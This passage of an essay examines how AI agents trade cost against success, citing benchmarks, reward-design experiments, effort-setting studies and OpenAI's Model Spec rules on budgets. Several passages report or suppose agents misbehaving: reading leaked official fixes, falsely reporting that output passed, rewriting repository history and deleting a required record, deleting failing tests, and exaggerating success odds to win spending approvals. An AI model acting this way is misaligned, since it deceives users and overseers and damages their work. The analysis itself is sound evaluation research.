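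Averages over all tasks also don't show whether an agent spends in the right places. *EcoAgent-Bench* (Wu, Gong and colleagues, 2026) has 304 tasks with priced tools. A local search costs 18 units, reading a document costs 22, and a deep-research tool costs 260. Some questions need only the cheap tools, while others depend on a fact that only deep research can find. A scripted agent that always paid for the expensive tools, and could read the answer once it reached it, succeeded on 76.3% of all tasks but on only 12.2% of the 82 tasks where it should have saved money. Wu and colleagues therefore score each agent by the lower of its success rates on those 82 tasks and on the rest.

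Real models both overspent and underspent. Gemini 2.5 Pro went over budget on 99% of the questions that a cheap search could answer. GPT-5.4 never used deep research on the 115 questions that required it. As a result, it had the lowest average cost of the three models tested with these prices, but the highest cost per success. Raising the budget above the price of deep research increased GPT-5.4's use of it only from 0% to 3%.

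An agent should also recognise when a task is hopeless. Lin, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *BAGEN*, record a rollout without a budget, replay it up to each turn, and ask the same model how much more it will need or whether success is now impossible. All five models they tested underestimated how much more they would need more often than they overestimated it. On rollouts that eventually failed, the models still judged success possible more than 70% of the time after using 60% of the budget. Skill at the task didn't guarantee good estimates. Claude Opus 4.7 solved 71.9% of the software bugs and GPT-5.2 Instant solved 57.8%, but the amount still needed fell within GPT-5.2's predicted range 44.3% of the time, compared with 30.3% for Claude.

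Stopping as soon as a model answered "impossible" would have saved 28% to 64% of the tokens used on failures, but it would have lowered the success rate by 1.6 to 4.2 percentage points. The saving may not be worth the lost repairs. Standard fails on 20% of bugs, and each failure costs $1.50 on average, so halving the cost of failures would save $0.15 per bug attempted. If a repair is worth $5, losing three repairs per hundred bugs attempted would cancel that saving.

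### Eleven training objectives on the same tasks

The most direct evidence on how rewards affect spending is the October 2026 comparison by Lamb and colleagues at Apple and Oxford. They trained Qwen3.5 models with 4 billion and 9 billion parameters using eleven objectives, ten of which take the budget into account and one of which rewards only success.

Each AppWorld agent had a single budget, set in turns, tool calls or generated tokens. The researchers also used BabyAI, a text-based grid world where an agent finds objects and opens doors. Its budget was in turns, each of which could contain several moves. With two model sizes, these four budgets make eight settings.

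To choose realistic AppWorld budgets, the researchers first trained the success-only agent and recorded how many turns it used per rollout. They set six training budgets at the 1st, 10th, 25th, 50th, 75th and 90th percentiles of those counts. For the larger model, these were 10, 15, 18, 22, 25 and 29 turns. The tests also included budgets not used in training, from 4 to 36 turns. At every budget, each agent attempted 168 new AppWorld tasks four times. For BabyAI, training and testing used the same six budgets, which ranged from 5 to 34 turns.

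In the formulas below, c is cost divided by budget, so c = 1.5 means 50% over budget. The overrun x is c − 1 for a rollout that overspends and 0 otherwise. Λ is a charge that rises during training when more than 5% of rollouts at a given budget overspend. The function σ(z) = 1 ÷ (1 + e^(−z)) rises smoothly from 0 to 1 and equals 0.5 at z = 0.

| Objective | Reward | Success at c = 1.5 | Failure at c = 1.5 | Average gap to best, in points |
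|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dual | R − 0.5 × min(x, 1), less Λ if over budget (Λ at most 0.5) | 0.25 to 0.75 | −0.75 to −0.25 | 2.92 |
| Gate | R within budget, 0 over it | 0 | 0 | 3.33 |
| Linear-Cost | R − min(1, c ÷ 2) | 0.25 | −0.75 | 3.75 |
| Sigmoid-Gate | R + 1 − 2σ(2x) | 0.54 | −0.46 | 3.82 |
| Sigmoid | R − σ(2(c − 1)) | 0.27 | −0.73 | 4.31 |
| Exp-Mag | R × e^(−2x) | 0.37 | 0 | 4.32 |
| Gate-Neg | R within budget, −1 over it | −1 | −1 | 6.00 |
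| Rate | R, less Λ if over budget (Λ at most 1) | 0 to 1 | −1 to 0 | 7.46 |
| Trunc | R, with a cutoff at the budget | 0 | 0 | 7.56 |
| Linear-Mag | R − 0.5 × min(x, 1) | 0.75 | −0.25 | 14.01 |

The last column compares the objectives by success within budget. If the best of the ten objectives solves 60% of tasks within a 15-turn budget and Gate solves 57%, Gate's gap at that budget is 3 percentage points. The researchers averaged these gaps over the budgets in each setting and then over the eight settings.

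This ranking excludes the untrained and success-only agents. With a token budget, the untrained 9-billion-parameter model stayed within its limit in fewer than half of its rollouts. The success-only agent did better, but it spent about the same whatever budget its instructions stated, although it spent more on harder tasks. The better budget-based rewards beat both agents on success within budget and on compliance, but some of the weaker ones didn't always beat the success-only agent.

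### Reading the ranking

Lamb and colleagues score agents by the share of tasks solved within budget, which is by definition the average Gate reward. They find it surprising that an objective as simple as Gate comes second, but this match makes the result less surprising. The other objectives reward something slightly different from what the test measures. The clearest case is Linear-Mag, which gives a reward of 0.75 to a success that runs 50% over budget, though the test counts it as a failure.

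Linear-Cost is an ordinary penalty up to twice the budget, with the price set at λ = 1 ÷ (2B). It came within half a point of Gate, so the experiment gives little reason to think that rewards with a jump at the budget are better in general than a steady price. However, the steady price also penalizes spending below the budget. With a $2.00 budget, the price would be 0.25 per dollar, and the bug-fixing agent would choose Quick even though Standard's average cost is within the budget.

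The −1 rule generally produced the best compliance but lowered success, which fits the earlier example of an agent with $0.50 left. It still had the highest success within budget at 16.1% of budgets, compared with 12.4% for Gate, so its large average gap reflects poor results at some budgets rather than at all of them. Sigmoid-Gate ranked first most often, at 20.1% of budgets.

The first six objectives are within 1.4 points of each other, which is too close to rank them with confidence. Each AppWorld success rate comes from 672 rollouts and has a standard error of up to 1.9 points. The highest of ten noisy scores also tends to be inflated by luck, so an equally good objective would tend to score below it.

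The random seed used in training also affects the results. Lamb and colleagues used one seed for most of the comparison, then retrained two objectives, Sigmoid-Gate and Linear-Mag, with two more seeds. Sigmoid-Gate's results differed by a few points between seeds, and Linear-Mag's by about ten points at medium budgets. Sigmoid-Gate still generally did better than Linear-Mag at tight and medium budgets, so Linear-Mag's last place is probably not due to noise.

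### Why it helps to let rollouts run past the budget

Gate's average gap is less than half as large as Trunc's, probably because only Gate lets training discourage what the agent does after it reaches the limit. Many of those actions, such as looking up the same document again, are probably habits that would waste money on another task before the agent reached the limit.

A tight budget creates another problem that neither Gate nor Trunc solves. Suppose four attempts with a budget of 10 turns all fail, after 12, 14, 18 and 24 turns. Gate scores them all 0, and Rate subtracts the same Λ from each, so the agent learns nothing from either. Dual's size penalty gives them −0.1, −0.2, −0.4 and −0.5. Subtracting the mean of −0.3 leaves advantages of +0.2, +0.1, −0.1 and −0.2, which push the agent towards shorter attempts until some fit the budget. This may be why Dual did so much better than Rate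 or Linear-Mag, each of which has only one of Dual's two penalties.

The comparison gave every objective the same number of updates rather than the same amount of computation, which probably favours Gate over Trunc, since Trunc uses less computation per update. When the researchers extended the Sigmoid-Gate and Linear-Mag runs from 120 updates to 200, success within budget improved at many budgets, so a method that used less computation per update might have closed some of the gap if it had been given more updates.

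### Spending by difficulty, and on new tasks

Agents trained on budget-based rewards generally used more turns or tokens when the task was harder and when the budget for them was larger. With tool-call budgets, the number of calls depended mostly on difficulty and changed little with the budget. Agents trained with Gate and Gate-Neg had fairly small overruns even though neither reward penalizes larger overruns more, so keeping overruns small doesn't require a penalty that grows with their size.

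The agents also learned to plan. In one BabyAI task with a budget of seven turns, an agent worked out its route, combined the seven moves needed to reach the second door into a single turn, and finished in four turns.

The improvements carried over, without further training, to harder AppWorld tasks with unfamiliar apps and to ASTRA, a set of 3,116 personal-assistant tasks involving email, calendars and contacts. Lamb and colleagues adapted ASTRA to the same Python interface as AppWorld, which made the two more alike.

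All of these tests used simulated environments and two sizes of one model family. The 9-billion-parameter model was allowed at most 768 tokens of reasoning, far fewer than commercial agents use on hard problems. Each agent also managed only one resource. An agent with a turn budget could save turns by making the same number of tool calls in fewer turns, and its tokens weren't counted. Someone who pays for turns, tool calls and tokens would need to test whether reducing one increases the others.

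### What higher effort settings buy

Users of commercial models can't change the training reward, but they can often choose an effort setting. Sun and colleagues tested eight models at different settings on mathematics, science questions, command-line tasks and software repairs. To measure overspending, they looked at tasks that a model solved at every setting, where extra effort can't improve the outcome. On these tasks the highest setting cost up to 42 times as much as the lowest, though most increases were far smaller. On the command-line tasks in Terminal-Bench, the highest tested setting cost 2.5 times as much as the low setting for GPT-5.6-sol and 3.0 times as much for Claude Sonnet 5.

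Switching reasoning off can also increase cost. On the tasks that it always solved, GPT-5.6-luna cost 4.58 times as much with no reasoning as at low effort, and averaged 21.5 calls instead of 5.4. It apparently made up for less thinking with more actions, each of which sent the growing history again. *ScrambleToolBench* (2026) likewise found that less reasoning doesn't reliably reduce the number of tokens per solved task, including tokens used on failures. For Gemini 3.1 Pro in the basic version of that test, this number stayed between 1,580 and 1,686 across effort levels.

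An agent usually solves more tasks overall at higher effort, but it can fail some that it solved at lower effort. When Sun and colleagues raised GPT-5.6-sol from its second-highest tested setting to its highest, it solved five new Terminal-Bench tasks and lost eight, going from 76 to 73 out of 89. This doesn't show that the extra effort did harm, because they ran each agent task only once per setting. A model that solves a task 90% of the time will fail about one repeat in ten at the same setting, which is close to the observed rate of eight losses in 76. In a second dataset with four runs per task, losses still occurred, but at rates comparable to chance.

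Some of the gains at high effort came from finding the official fix rather than working out a repair. In the original version of the software test, the files included the project's history, which sometimes contained that fix. GPT-5.6-sol read it on 15.9% of tasks at low effort and 75.0% at the highest. When the researchers removed the history and restricted internet access, the model's success rate at the highest effort fell from 77.3% to 59.1%. A tester who misses this kind of leak could conclude that extra effort makes an agent better at repairing software, when it actually makes the agent search more thoroughly for the answer.

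### Paying for more effort only after a failure

Sun and colleagues suggest starting at the lowest effort setting and retrying at the highest only if a check shows the first attempt failed. On Terminal-Bench, this raised Kimi K3's success rate from 73.0% to 84.3% and cut its cost by 30.5%, compared with always using the highest setting. Success rates rose for all eight models, but cost fell for only four.

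The improvement in success is partly built into the comparison. The researchers calculated the results from recorded runs, so the two-step method succeeds whenever either run did and can't do worse than the high-effort run alone. A fairer comparison gives every method a second attempt. They did this with 113 longer software tasks, which produced these results for GPT-5.6-sol:

| First attempt, then retry after failure | Success | Average cost |
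|---|---|---|
| Low, then low | 59.6% | $1.69 |
| Low, then highest tested | 76.8% | $3.80 |
| Highest tested, then highest tested | 79.9% | $6.04 |

Moving from the first row to the second costs about $12 for each additional solved task, and moving from the second to the third costs about $73. Starting low is therefore a good choice for anyone who values a solution at between $12 and $73. Starting low needs a reliable check, such as tests that the agent can't alter. Asking a model to choose its own effort level from the task description gave no consistent advantage over choosing at random.

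### Measuring needless spending

The total cost of a rollout doesn't show how much of it was wasted. Zeng, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *How Do AI Agents Waste Your Money?*, had a language model read complete rollouts and mark what the agent could have left out. They counted repeating information already in view, fetching it again, and padding as strict waste. A fourth kind, detours, covers work that was reasonable to try but turned out to be unnecessary. Across all four kinds, about 18% of the output tokens were waste, and detours made up most of it for nearly every model.

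To check these judgements, the researchers cut repetition and padding from Kimi K3's reasoning as it worked, then had it choose its next action from the shortened version.

| Reasoning deleted | Bugs solved in SWE-bench Verified | Tasks solved in MCP-Atlas |
|---|---|---|
| None | 89.0% | 65.0% |
| Marked repetition and padding (41% and 46%) | 89.5% | 62.3% |
| All | 73.0% | 56.0% |

MCP-Atlas tests agents on a large collection of unfamiliar tools. The deletions did little damage, though the 2.7-point loss on MCP-Atlas may be real. In a separate test, deleting the marked text from only the first turn reduced success on MCP-Atlas from 75.3% to 65.6%. Nine tasks got worse and none got better. Text that looks redundant at the start may help the agent settle on a plan.

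These figures show how much a better-trained model might leave out. They don't mean that a user could save 41% to 46% of the bill, because Kimi K3 had already generated the deleted text, and the judge and the new response cost extra.

The method also misses some waste. When Zeng and colleagues cut off internet access, agents kept trying to install software they could no longer reach. Output rose substantially, but the measured share of waste fell because each retry looked reasonable on its own. A tester should therefore look at total spending on failed tasks as well as the share of text that a judge would delete.

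At its highest effort setting, Kimi K3 produced 6.6 times as many reasoning tokens as at low effort, and the judge still considered 66% of that reasoning useful, so the added text wasn't all removable. Task outcomes show more clearly when extra tokens stopped helping. Average success rose from 69.7% at low effort to 78.4% at high effort, but didn't measurably improve between high and maximum effort, where 81% of the additional tokens went to tasks whose outcome didn't change.

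How well an agent spends can depend as much on its instructions and surrounding software as on the model. Weinberger and Hozez (2026), in *Prompt-Induced Waste in Coding Agents*, found that asking an agent for several approaches before it chose one multiplied reasoning tokens by 2.4 to 7.4 without a credible gain in success. Rollouts with the most redundant checking had a median cost about 18 times that of rollouts with none, again with no gain in success. Moving the same model from one coding program to another changed the cost per success by a factor of 5 to 30.

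Their tasks were easy, however, with a success rate of 96.5% under the ordinary instructions, so extra checking had little room to help. *From Dead Code and Static Requirements to Working Engines* (2026) notes the same limitation in its own test, where Claude Opus 5 got identical scores at all five effort levels. Such tasks can reveal wasted effort but can't show whether effort is useful. Identical scores can also be a sign of a faulty test. In that study, the researchers found two defects in the scoring program after seeing the same failures at every level.

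### What tests of finished models can't show about training

None of these studies can establish whether a deployed model overspends because of its reward. Repeated checks could come from training that rewards only success, a small penalty on tokens, a generous budget, or instructions to be certain. Many combinations of penalty and budget could produce the same spending at one setting.

Comparing models is a weak test of penalties against constraints. According to Sun and colleagues, Thinking Machines Lab trained its Inkling model with a cost per token that depends on the requested effort, while Kimi K3's developers penalised rollouts that exceeded a token budget. The two models also differ in size, training data and much else, any of which could explain a difference in their spending. Effort settings mean different things in different models. Qwen3 enforces its limits by interrupting the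 model's reasoning, whereas OpenAI trained gpt-oss to follow effort keywords in its instructions. Some developers also disclose only part of their method.

To isolate the effect of the reward, a developer has to start from one model and change only the reward, as Lamb and colleagues did. Outsiders can still test how the finished agent spends, which is what matters to a buyer.

### A short test procedure

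1. Choose tasks that the agent hasn't trained on. Include some that it nearly always solves, some that it sometimes solves, and some that are impossible.
2. Keep the instructions, tools, software and prices the same throughout, and remove any copies of the answers.
3. Run every task at least four times at a tight, a middling and a generous budget. Let rollouts continue past the budget, with a much higher limit for safety.
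4. Run the same tests on an agent trained for success alone. To compare two rewards, train at least two agents with each.
5. Report success within budget, compliance, average overrun and cost per success separately for each budget and level of difficulty. Include the cost of failures.
6. Read some of the cheapest and most expensive rollouts, both successes and failures.

With 100 tasks, this takes 1,200 rollouts per agent, or about $1,800 at Standard's average cost. Each budget gets 400 rollouts, so the standard error is about 2.5 points for a success rate near 50%, and larger if repeated runs of a task tend to agree. A test of this size could reveal an agent that ignores its budget, but it couldn't distinguish Dual from Gate.

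Low spending needs as much scrutiny as high spending. When Weinberger and Hozez gave agents an ambiguous task and told them to stop early, three of five runs failed the hidden tests because the agent hadn't read a requirements file in the project. All five runs with ordinary instructions passed.

| Where to look | Sign of overspending | Sign of underspending |
|---|---|---|
| Easy tasks | Cost rises with the budget, but success doesn't | Success is lower than before cost entered the reward |
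| Hard tasks | The agent repeats failed actions until the money runs out | The agent stops with money left on tasks that it can solve by continuing |
| Impossible tasks | Failures cost more than successes | The agent gives up before it has looked at the evidence |
| The end of a rollout | The agent reruns tests that have already passed | The agent submits a patch without testing it |
| A change of budget | A tighter budget doesn't reduce spending | The agent avoids a useful tool even when it can afford it |

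## What each formulation assumes about helpfulness

Tests show how an agent uses resources, but judging whether it uses them well requires an idea of what the user wanted. Treating cost as a penalty assumes something different about what the user wanted than treating it as a constraint does.

With a penalty, the most helpful agent produces the greatest net benefit, given an exchange rate that someone has set between success and cost. It turns down work that costs more than it is worth, and every dollar it saves raises its reward. With a constraint, the most helpful agent achieves as much as it can within the budget the user allowed. It doesn't need to know what a repair is worth, and its reward doesn't increase if it leaves part of the budget unspent.

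People make both assumptions when they help each other. Someone who gives a friend $1,000 to buy a laptop may want the best laptop for $1,000, which treats cost as a constraint, or a decent one and some change, which treats cost as a penalty. The friend can't tell which from the amount alone.

Two versions of the bug-fixing agent illustrate where the two ideas differ in practice. The "price agent" trained with a penalty of 0.1 per dollar spent, which is the right penalty if a repair is worth $10. The "budget agent" trained under a spending cap that its user states for each task, and it receives a reward of 0 for a repair that costs more than the cap.

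### A task that isn't worth its cost

Suppose a programmer asks for a fix to a formatting error in an internal log, and the fix is worth $0.50 to the company. Standard costs $1.50 and works 80% of the time, so it produces $0.40 of value on average, and the company loses an average of $1.10 after paying for it.

With a $2.00 cap, the budget agent uses Standard because the job fits the cap and only success counts. The price agent also uses Standard, which scores 0.80 − 0.15 = 0.65, compared with 0 for leaving the bug alone. It would skip the bug only if the price were set for a repair worth $0.50, which is 2 per dollar. At that price, even Quick scores 0.60 − 1.00 = −0.40. So a penalty makes an agent turn down work that isn't worth its cost only if the price reflects what that task is worth.

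Even if cost is weighted correctly, the agent could be wrong to refuse, because the programmer may know that another program reads the log and crashes on the error. OpenAI warns against this kind of guessing in the latest version of its Model Spec, its public description of how its models should behave. It argues that a model which privately decides what someone "really" wants replaces their judgement with its own, in a passage the blogger thezvi quotes in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*.

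The agent could instead say that the fix will cost about $1.50 and ask whether to go ahead. If the programmer takes 30 seconds to read and answer, the question costs about $0.28 at the average US wage. Since an unwanted repair loses $1.10, asking saves money on average when the chance of a "no" is above about 25%. That chance is usually lower, because people mostly request things they want. OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025) also warns that confirming trivial actions can teach users to approve everything automatically. Asking once about a whole category, such as cosmetic bugs, costs less and probably gets a more careful answer.

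### Money left over after an adequate result

Suppose the user allows the agent to spend $5.00. After spending $1.50, the agent has a patch that passes the available tests and has a 90% chance of being right. Spending the other $3.50 on further checks would raise that chance to 92%.

The price agent submits the patch without running the checks, because the two percentage points would add 0.02 to its score and the $3.50 would subtract 0.35. The budget agent runs the checks. If they added nothing, it would have no reason to run or skip them, and its choice would depend on habits left over from training.

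Most users would probably want it to stop. People tend to state a limit to say what they can accept, not what they hope to spend. In an example thezvi quotes from the new Model Spec, a user asks for chicken pad thai from any nearby restaurant if it costs less than $20. An agent that picked a $19 dish over an equally good $12 one would follow the instruction but miss its purpose. Exceptions include a credit that expires tonight, or a patch so important that raising the chance of a correct repair by two percentage points is worth $3.50, which would be true if a correct repair were worth more than $175.

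Stopping early is also easier to correct. If the agent submits at $1.50 and lists the checks it skipped, the user can still pay for them, but the user can't recover the other $3.50 once the agent has spent it. An honest report therefore removes most of the need to ask the user a question in this case. However, a penalty gives the agent a reason to skip checks and no reason to disclose that it did, unless the scoring program also reads the final message. A developer can have the program compare that message with the log of commands and withhold the reward if the agent claims to have run a test that it didn't.

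### A 5% overrun that would turn failure into success

Suppose the agent has a $2.00 cap and has spent $1.95, and its patch fails one test. Spending another $0.15 would almost certainly fix the patch, but would bring the total to $2.10.

The price agent continues because the extra work costs 0.015 and gains nearly 1. The budget agent scores 0 whether it stops or finishes, so it has no reason to finish. Under the harsher rule, which gives −1 for overspending, it has a strong reason to stop. Stopping saves fifteen cents but loses the user a $10 repair.

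OpenAI tells its models not to exceed agreed limits, even though most users would rather pay more. Under the 2025 Model Spec, an agent must keep to the scope it agreed with the user, even when going further seems best for the user. If a wider scope would help a lot, the agent must ask the user to approve it. According to Clubic's *OpenAI veut que ChatGPT comprenne vos intentions*, the current version is just as strict. An agent booking a business trip to London with a $4,000 budget and a 24-hour deadline may never exceed either.

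That looks excessive for ten cents, but agents are poor judges of how close they are to finishing. The models that Lin and colleagues tested usually underestimated how much more they would need. Suppose the last edit costs $0.10 and really has only a 50% chance of working each time. Each attempt is still worth making for the price agent, which gives up 0.01 for an expected gain of 0.5. It will spend another $0.20 on average and more than $0.30 one time in eight, and the price doesn't make it stop at any particular total. Allowing a 10% tolerance only moves the cap to $2.20, and an agent that needs $2.25 then has the same problem.

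Asking works well here if the user is around to answer. The agent has to stop a little short of the cap so it has enough budget left to tell the user which test fails and what the fix should cost. If the job runs overnight, the agent can save the patch and wait. A user who needs the work done by morning can approve some extra spending in advance.

A tight limit can also push an agent to sacrifice something the limit doesn't count, such as honesty. In another case that Clubic describes, a user tells the agent to get a $150 flight-change fee cancelled by any means, and the airline makes exceptions only for bereaved travellers. Inventing a death in the family would save the $150, but OpenAI requires the agent to admit that it failed and ask whether the user is willing to pay. The bug-fixing agent could similarly delete the failing test at almost no cost. Both formulations make dishonest shortcuts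 more attractive because these are often the lowest-cost actions available, so the designer has to block them through the task reward.

### Two users who value an hour very differently

Suppose the agent can fix a bug in an hour for $2, or split the work among subagents and finish in half an hour for $12. If the user does nothing else while waiting, the total cost depends on what an hour is worth to them.

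| Value of the user's hour | One hour for $2.00 | Half an hour for $12.00 |
|---|---|---|
| $10 (a student) | $12.00 | $17.00 |
| $33.54 (the average US wage) | $35.54 | $28.77 |
| $100 (a consultant) | $102.00 | $62.00 |

An agent that values everyone's time at the average wage always chooses the faster method, which costs the student $5.00 more than necessary. An agent that values an hour at less than $20 always chooses the slower method, which costs the consultant $40.00. The average wage makes sense for a research estimate like that of Sun and colleagues, but it is less suitable for a product because the developer can find out who the user is.

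Budgets work well here because each user can set their own. The student can allow $5.00 and no deadline, and the consultant can allow $15.00 and 40 minutes. Neither has to work out an hourly rate, but both need a rough idea of what such tasks cost. With a $15.00 cap and no deadline, both methods fit the budget, and the budget agent has no reason to prefer either.

The same attempt can be worth making for one user and not for another. It is worth making only if its value to the user exceeds the value of the time it takes, as in Mahmood's model of a flat subscription. If the result is worth $20 and an hour-long attempt succeeds 80% of the time, the attempt is worth $16 before counting the wait. A student whose time is worth $10 an hour gains $6 from it, while a consultant whose time is worth $100 an hour loses $84.

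Few people could say what their time is worth, but "Would you pay $10 to have this half an hour sooner?" is easy to answer, and the agent can remember the answer. If it doesn't ask, it has to assume what the user wants. The 2025 Model Spec has models assume that users want what an average, reasonable person would want, which has the same weakness as the average wage. The 2026 version adds a better option, described in Infobae's *ChatGPT ahora tiene su propio manual de ética y valores* (2026). A model comparing job offers may rely on a preference the user mentioned earlier, such as predictable hours, if it makes the assumption visible and lets the user correct it. A coding agent could also say that it paid for the faster method because the user had mentioned a noon deadline.

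### Who sets the number

Fixing the weight on the cost penalty, λ, in training applies the developer's judgement to every user. Users never see λ, and can't raise it for a trivial bug or lower it for an urgent one. An effort setting gives users some of that choice, but the developer still decides what "low" and "high" mean.

The developer can also change those meanings later. According to an OpenAI help page, the company lowered the Standard and Light thinking times of its reasoning models on January 10, 2026, because it had observed that users preferred faster responses. It also lowered the Extended setting for GPT-5.2 by mistake, and people who had chosen that setting got less thinking than intended until OpenAI restored it on February 4.

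A user would have had trouble noticing this from the answers alone. Sun and colleagues describe reasoning effort as a credence good, the economists' term for something whose value buyers can't judge even after they have it. After a car repair, for example, a driver can tell that the car runs again but not whether it needed the new part. Similarly, someone who pays for high effort can see that the bug is fixed but not whether low effort would have fixed it too. Running the task again to find out usually costs more than the information is worth.

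The agent's own account isn't reliable evidence of success either. On one Terminal-Bench task, GPT-5.6-sol at its highest tested effort reported that its output met a numerical requirement, but the output failed the grading program's check. The low-effort run passed. On another task, cleaning up a code repository, GLM-5.2 did more checking at maximum effort but also rewrote the project's history and removed a record that it had to keep. Its lower-effort run passed. A user without the grading program would have seen a longer, more careful-looking log and probably trusted it more.

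A large customer can find this out by experiment. To have an 80% chance of detecting the difference between Standard's 80% success rate and Thorough's 90%, a company would need to try each on about 200 bugs. This would cost around $1,100, which a company with 10,000 bugs a month can afford but which wouldn't make sense for someone with three bugs a month.

For everyone else, a budget limits how much money they can waste, though they still can't tell whether the last dollar improved the result. An effort setting offers less protection than its name suggests. Sun and colleagues found that effort acts more like a fixed multiplier on computation than like an upper limit that the model adjusts to the task. A user who chooses "high" expecting the model to use it only when necessary is therefore likely to overpay on easy tasks.

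Budgets also create an incentive problem, because a provider that charges by the token earns more when users set generous budgets and the agent uses them in full, as agents trained only to succeed within budget tend to do. Many providers hide the reasoning they charge for, so their users can't check it. Sun and colleagues want providers to make reasoning charges verifiable and to specify what each effort level controls. That would help against padded bills, but it wouldn't make effort an ordinary good, because even an accurate bill can include reasoning the task didn't need.

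### Whether to count the developer's own computation

A developer that sells flat-rate subscriptions has a reasonable argument for including its own computing expense in the agent's reward. Computing capacity is limited, and subscribers with no reason to economise can slow the service for each other or force the fee up. Suppose a repair is worth $10 to a subscriber. Using Thorough instead of Standard raises the chance of success by ten percentage points, worth $1.00, and takes $2.50 of computation. If the agent ignores that expense, subscribers' fees eventually cover $2.50 of spending for $1.00 of benefit.

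The objection is that a subscriber who asks for help with a bug gets an agent that is partly working to lower the developer's bill. If this repair is worth $50, Thorough's extra ten points are worth $5.00 and still take only $2.50 of computation. An agent with a price set for $10 repairs still stops at Standard, so the subscriber loses $5.00 to save the developer $2.50. An API customer would pay the extra $2.50, but the subscriber can't and probably never learns that there was a choice.

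The 2025 Model Spec bars models from pursuing revenue or upselling for OpenAI as a goal. In its example, a user on the free plan is short of money and needs only quick coding hints and help with emails, and the model should say that the free plan may be enough. OpenAI's *Our approach to the Model Spec* says the company intends to optimise responses for the user's benefit and not for revenue. Neither passage mentions the cost of serving the user, and a company could adopt a token penalty either to benefit users or to save money. When OpenAI shortened thinking times in January, it gave users' preference for speed as its reason. Shorter thinking also saves computation, so outsiders can't tell how much each consideration mattered.

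It seems fairer to limit the developer's cost with a published allowance, such as a number of long tasks per week, than to hide that cost in the reward. The subscriber can then save the allowance for the $50 repair, and the agent can act entirely in the subscriber's interest within it. Developers can also save computation without making the result worse. DeepSeek designed V4.1-Flash to use only 8 billion of its 552 billion main parameters for each token it reads, and cut the memory it keeps for each token of history to about a quarter of the previous model's. Both changes make a long rollout cheaper to serve without shortening it.

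### What OpenAI's rules say about spending

The Model Spec shows where OpenAI would rank costs and where it would weigh them, though it doesn't contain a reward function. *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI*, which announced the October 2026 version, says that models increasingly need good judgement in situations their instructions don't cover, while staying faithful to human intent and oversight. In decisions about money, models exercise that judgement within fixed limits.

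In the 2025 version, the agent and the user agree on a scope that covers what the agent may do, how much time and money it may spend, and when it has to ask. OpenAI suggests storing this as a record with fields such as "max_cost" and "latest_time", which correspond directly to the budget B in the constraint formulation. Every scope must also include an end time, after which the agent stops until someone renews the scope. No amount of benefit justifies exceeding the scope.

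Developers' instructions also rank above users'. If a company builds a coding tool with a $2.00 cap on each bug, the company's programmers can't get the agent to spend $4.00 on one. OpenAI gives developers this freedom partly because it expects those who restrict users too much to lose business to competitors. That is less reassuring when users can't judge what the extra spending would have bought.

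Within the limits, OpenAI has the agent weigh costs, keeping each action in proportion to the goal and side effects small. The 2025 list of side effects includes buying tickets and deleting files, and OpenAI adds that generating tokens alone can use up the user's time and money. An agent following these rules would not spend $3.50 on nearly useless checks just because the budget allowed it. When the user's preferred balance of cost, speed and quality is unclear, the agent should ask the user if practical, and otherwise make an assumption that a range of users would accept.

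The October 2026 revision changed the rule on side effects from a root-level rule, which nobody in a conversation could override, to a user-level default, which a user can explicitly override. Thezvi regrets this as a demotion. The change seems right for spending, because someone whose credit expires at midnight should be able to tell the agent to use all of it.

Staying within a budget doesn't make every purchase acceptable, however. In one example Clubic reports, a user lets the agent pay a supplier's recurring invoices below $5,000 without asking. The agent must still stop if the supplier's bank details change, because that is a common sign of fraud. No choice of λ or B would produce this behaviour, because a $200 invoice with changed bank details can be as suspicious as a $4,900 one.

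These are rules about what an agent should do in a given situation. Thezvi contrasts them with Anthropic's constitution for its Claude models, which emphasizes character and virtue more. A rule such as "never exceed max_cost" is much easier to turn into a training signal than good character is, and easier for a user to check afterwards. OpenAI acknowledges that its models don't yet fully follow the Model Spec, so its agents may still spend in ways the document rules out.

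### A cap, a small price and a request for more

OpenAI's rules suggest a design that combines both formulations. The user sets a cap, the developer adds a small price on spending below it, and the agent can ask for more when it gets near the cap. One possible scoring scheme is:

- R − 0.01 × C for any rollout that stays within the cap or within an extension that the user approves
- −1 for spending more than that
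- a further deduction of 0.03 for each request, because 30 seconds of the user's time costs about $0.28 and the repair is worth $10

At a price of 0.01 per dollar, the agent spends another dollar only if it adds at least one percentage point to the chance of success. In the earlier $5.00 allowance case, the final $3.50 of checks would add 0.02 to the chance of success and incur a penalty of 0.035, so the agent stops before them. But this small price only prevents nearly useless spending. It implies that a repair is worth $100, so under a $5.00 cap the agent chooses Thorough. If a repair is really worth $10, that choice loses $1.50 per bug compared with Standard. A company that knows what its repairs are worth should use the true price instead.

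The −1 rule does less harm here than it does on its own, because the agent can ask before a small overrun. An agent that needs $0.15 for a 90% chance of success, and expects the user to agree 80% of the time, scores

0.8 × (0.9 − 0.0015) − 0.03 ≈ 0.69

by asking, which is far better than giving up. If its chance of success were only 3%, the same calculation would give slightly less than zero, so it would stop without bothering the user.

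During training, a program has to play the user and decide which requests to approve. This creates a new temptation, because an agent that exaggerates its chances will get more approvals. The designer can counter it by having the agent state a probability of success and deducting the squared error:

(stated probability − outcome)², where the outcome is 1 for success and 0 for failure

If the true chance of success is 30%, an agent loses 0.21 on average by forecasting honestly and 0.57 by claiming 90%. Suppose the exaggeration raises the chance of approval from 20% to 80%. The agent then gains 0.6 × 0.3 = 0.18 in expected successes but loses an additional 0.36 on the forecast, so it does better by being honest. The training program has to require a forecast from every rollout that nears the cap, or the agent could avoid the deduction by never asking for more. It also has to let refused rollouts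 continue so that their forecasts can be scored against the outcome.

An agent could still learn to give a low estimate and then ask for more money in small amounts. For example, it might say that $2.00 will be enough and then ask for another $0.50 four times. Each request looks small compared with the money already spent, so the user ends up paying $4.00, which they might have refused at the start. Allowing only one request per task, with an estimate of the total, makes this harder.

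The 2025 Model Spec requires subagents to work under the same scope as the agent that started them. If the software applies this by copying a $2.00 limit to each of four subagents, they can spend $8.00 in total, so it should give them one shared balance instead.

There is little training evidence for such a design. Lamb and colleagues tested only fixed budgets, so their results can't show whether agents would learn to ask at the right moments or ask every time. A developer would have to measure how often users approve requests, how often the approved work succeeds, and whether users still read the requests after the first few weeks.

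Designers must also decide how firmly a cap should bind the person who set it. In an example from OpenAI's new rules, a user has asked the model to stop them from ordering sweets on impulse. If the user later asks for a chocolate cake, the model checks once and places the order if the user confirms. A spending cap would work the same way, so a user who wrote "never more than $20 a night" could lift the limit at 2 a.m. with one more message. Thezvi argues that people should be able to bind themselves more tightly. For money, the simplest way is a limit in the billing settings that the agent can't change and the user can raise only after a delay.
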